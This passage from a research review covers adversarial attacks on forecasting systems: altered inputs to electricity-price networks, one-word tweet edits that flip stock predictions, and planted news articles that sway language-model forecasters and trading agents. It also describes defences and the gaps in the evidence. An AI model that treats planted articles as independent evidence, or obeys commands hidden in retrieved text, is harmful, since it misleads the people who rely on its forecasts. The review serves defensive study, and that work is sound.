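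Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, found this effect in simulations of factories that shift production to cheap hours. A neural network forecast German day-ahead prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power, and the attacker altered those inputs with full knowledge of the network. One attack made the price forecast as wrong as possible, while the other tried to invert the daily price profile. The first attack moved the forecast two to three times as far, but the second cost the factories more.

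The table gives the results of the second attack for four electrolysis processes in November 2024. The limits are roughly in standard deviations of each input.

| Process | Savings from shifting production | Extra cost, limit of 0.1 | Extra cost, limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
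| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person looking at the inputs could miss changes of up to 0.1 but would easily notice larger ones. At that limit, the attack cost the factories only 4% to 7% of their savings. At 0.5, it removed most of the savings, and the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore the forecasts and run at a constant rate.

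The attack's effect also depended on the season. In a separate test over all of 2024, with a limit of 0.5, shifting production still saved money in the summer months, but winter savings fell to about zero. Solar power gives summer prices a strong daily pattern that the attack could not easily reverse.

These results show the conflict between the premises most clearly, because the changes that would escape notice hardly affect the decision. A different attack could do more harm, since this attacker reversed the price profile without calculating which errors would cost a particular factory most. The researchers also set the limit of 0.1 by inspecting the data themselves and did not test it with operators or a detector.

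### One altered word in a tweet

Attackers can often manipulate text data without breaking into a system, because forecasters collect posts and articles that anyone can publish. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three neural networks that predict from tweets and past prices whether a share will rise or fall. The attacker copied a relevant tweet, replaced one word with a near-synonym and posted the result as a quotation of the original. In one example, changing "filled" to "exercised" turned a predicted rise into a predicted fall.

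The attack reversed 12% to 20% of the predictions tested, compared with 5% to 12% for random changes. In a simulation of about two years of trading, a portfolio that followed one of the networks ended at 43% of its starting value under attack and 75% without the attack. Because the strategy lost money either way, few investors would have kept using it for two years.

Xie and colleagues attacked only predictions that were correct. An attacker cannot know in advance which ones those are, and reversing a wrong prediction helps the investor. If a network is right 60% of the time, reversing 17% of its correct predictions lowers its accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but reversing 17% of all its predictions lowers it by only about 3. An attacker who only wants the network to predict a fall on a certain day does not need to know which predictions are correct.

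In April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and Xie and colleagues cite a resulting loss of $136 billion in market value within 60 seconds. The attack relied on people's trust in the account, and it misled traders in general rather than a particular forecasting model.

### Planted news and language models

Some forecasting systems now have a language model search the news and estimate the probability of an event. Research on attacking these systems is very recent, but the experiments from 2026 had similar results. Lu (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, studied an attacker who can publish articles but has no access to the model, its search tool or its users' questions. One planted article per question moved 56% of forecasts from one side of 0.5 to the other, and five articles moved 69% to 73%.

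Those percentages overstate the effect, because a small shift is enough to move a forecast near 0.5 to the other side. Five planted articles shifted the probabilities by 0.13 to 0.22 compared with adding neutral articles. Accuracy still fell severely, with the Brier score rising from 0.18 to 0.37. Always forecasting 0.5 would give a better score of 0.25.

Repeating a claim across several articles is persuasive if the forecaster treats the articles as independent. Suppose the starting probability is 0.3, and an article of a certain kind is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen. One such article justifies raising the probability to 0.46, and five independent ones justify 0.93. If one person wrote all five, together they justify no more than 0.46. Lu also found that the publisher named on the article made no difference, so the models did not discount unfamiliar sources.

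*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested two deployed systems, the AIA Forecaster and one based on Grok, on questions about shares and questions from real prediction markets. The attacker knew only the question and wrote a single plausible article. In one set of tests, the researchers added the article to the news archive and let each system search as usual. The deployed systems were no harder to mislead than a simple forecaster that searches once. When the attacker planted two articles with opposite claims, the written explanation mentioned the conflict but the probability did not reflect it.

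A genuine article in the same position changed the forecast only a third as often as a fabricated one. The paper concludes that the false claim causes the effect, not the presence of another document. But part of the difference may arise because a fabricated article can be written to be decisive, while most real news has little bearing on the question. A good forecaster should respond more to stronger evidence if it has no reason to doubt it.

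The defence in *One Fabrication Is Enough* makes 48 calls to a language model instead of one, discards two fifths of the genuine news it finds and withholds more decisions. It also requires control over the search index, which someone who relies on an outside search engine does not have.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) extends the question to trading decisions, using roughly 10,000 choices by language models to buy, sell or hold shares. Strict trading rules can stop a model from obeying a command hidden in a text, but a model that follows its rules perfectly may still trade on false information. An earlier review by the same team found that none of 15 academic trading schemes both verified the origin of a news item and compared it with other outlets' reports.

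### Which premises have evidence

| System | Access to the inputs | Quality control | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Assumed | One statistical test, without assimilation | Demonstrated on the published model | Not tested |
| FourCastNet | Assumed | Limits on size and smoothness only | Demonstrated in a few cases | Not tested |
| Electricity demand | Assumed | Limits on the changes only | Demonstrated on the researchers' own models | Simulated, with shortages and failed restoration |
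| Electricity prices | Assumed | Judged by eye | Demonstrated on the researchers' own model | Simulated, with little harm from changes that are hard to see |
| Shares, from tweets | Plausible, since anyone can post | Similar wording, but no test of real filters | Demonstrated on research models | Simulated trading |
| Events, from news | Plausible, but researchers placed the articles in the archive | Tested with the systems' own search | Demonstrated on deployed systems | Tested only on trading agents |

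Researchers have firmly established that altering the inputs changes the forecasts. They have mostly assumed that an attacker can get access, and have simulated the decisions based on the forecasts. The simulated results depend heavily on how much reserve or flexibility the user has. None of these studies follows one attack through all four steps on a system in use.

The gap is widest for weather. Closing it would take an experiment that alters one satellite's raw observations and runs them through a real assimilation system with its usual checks. For systems that forecast from news articles, the main untested step is whether their archives would collect a false article published by a stranger.
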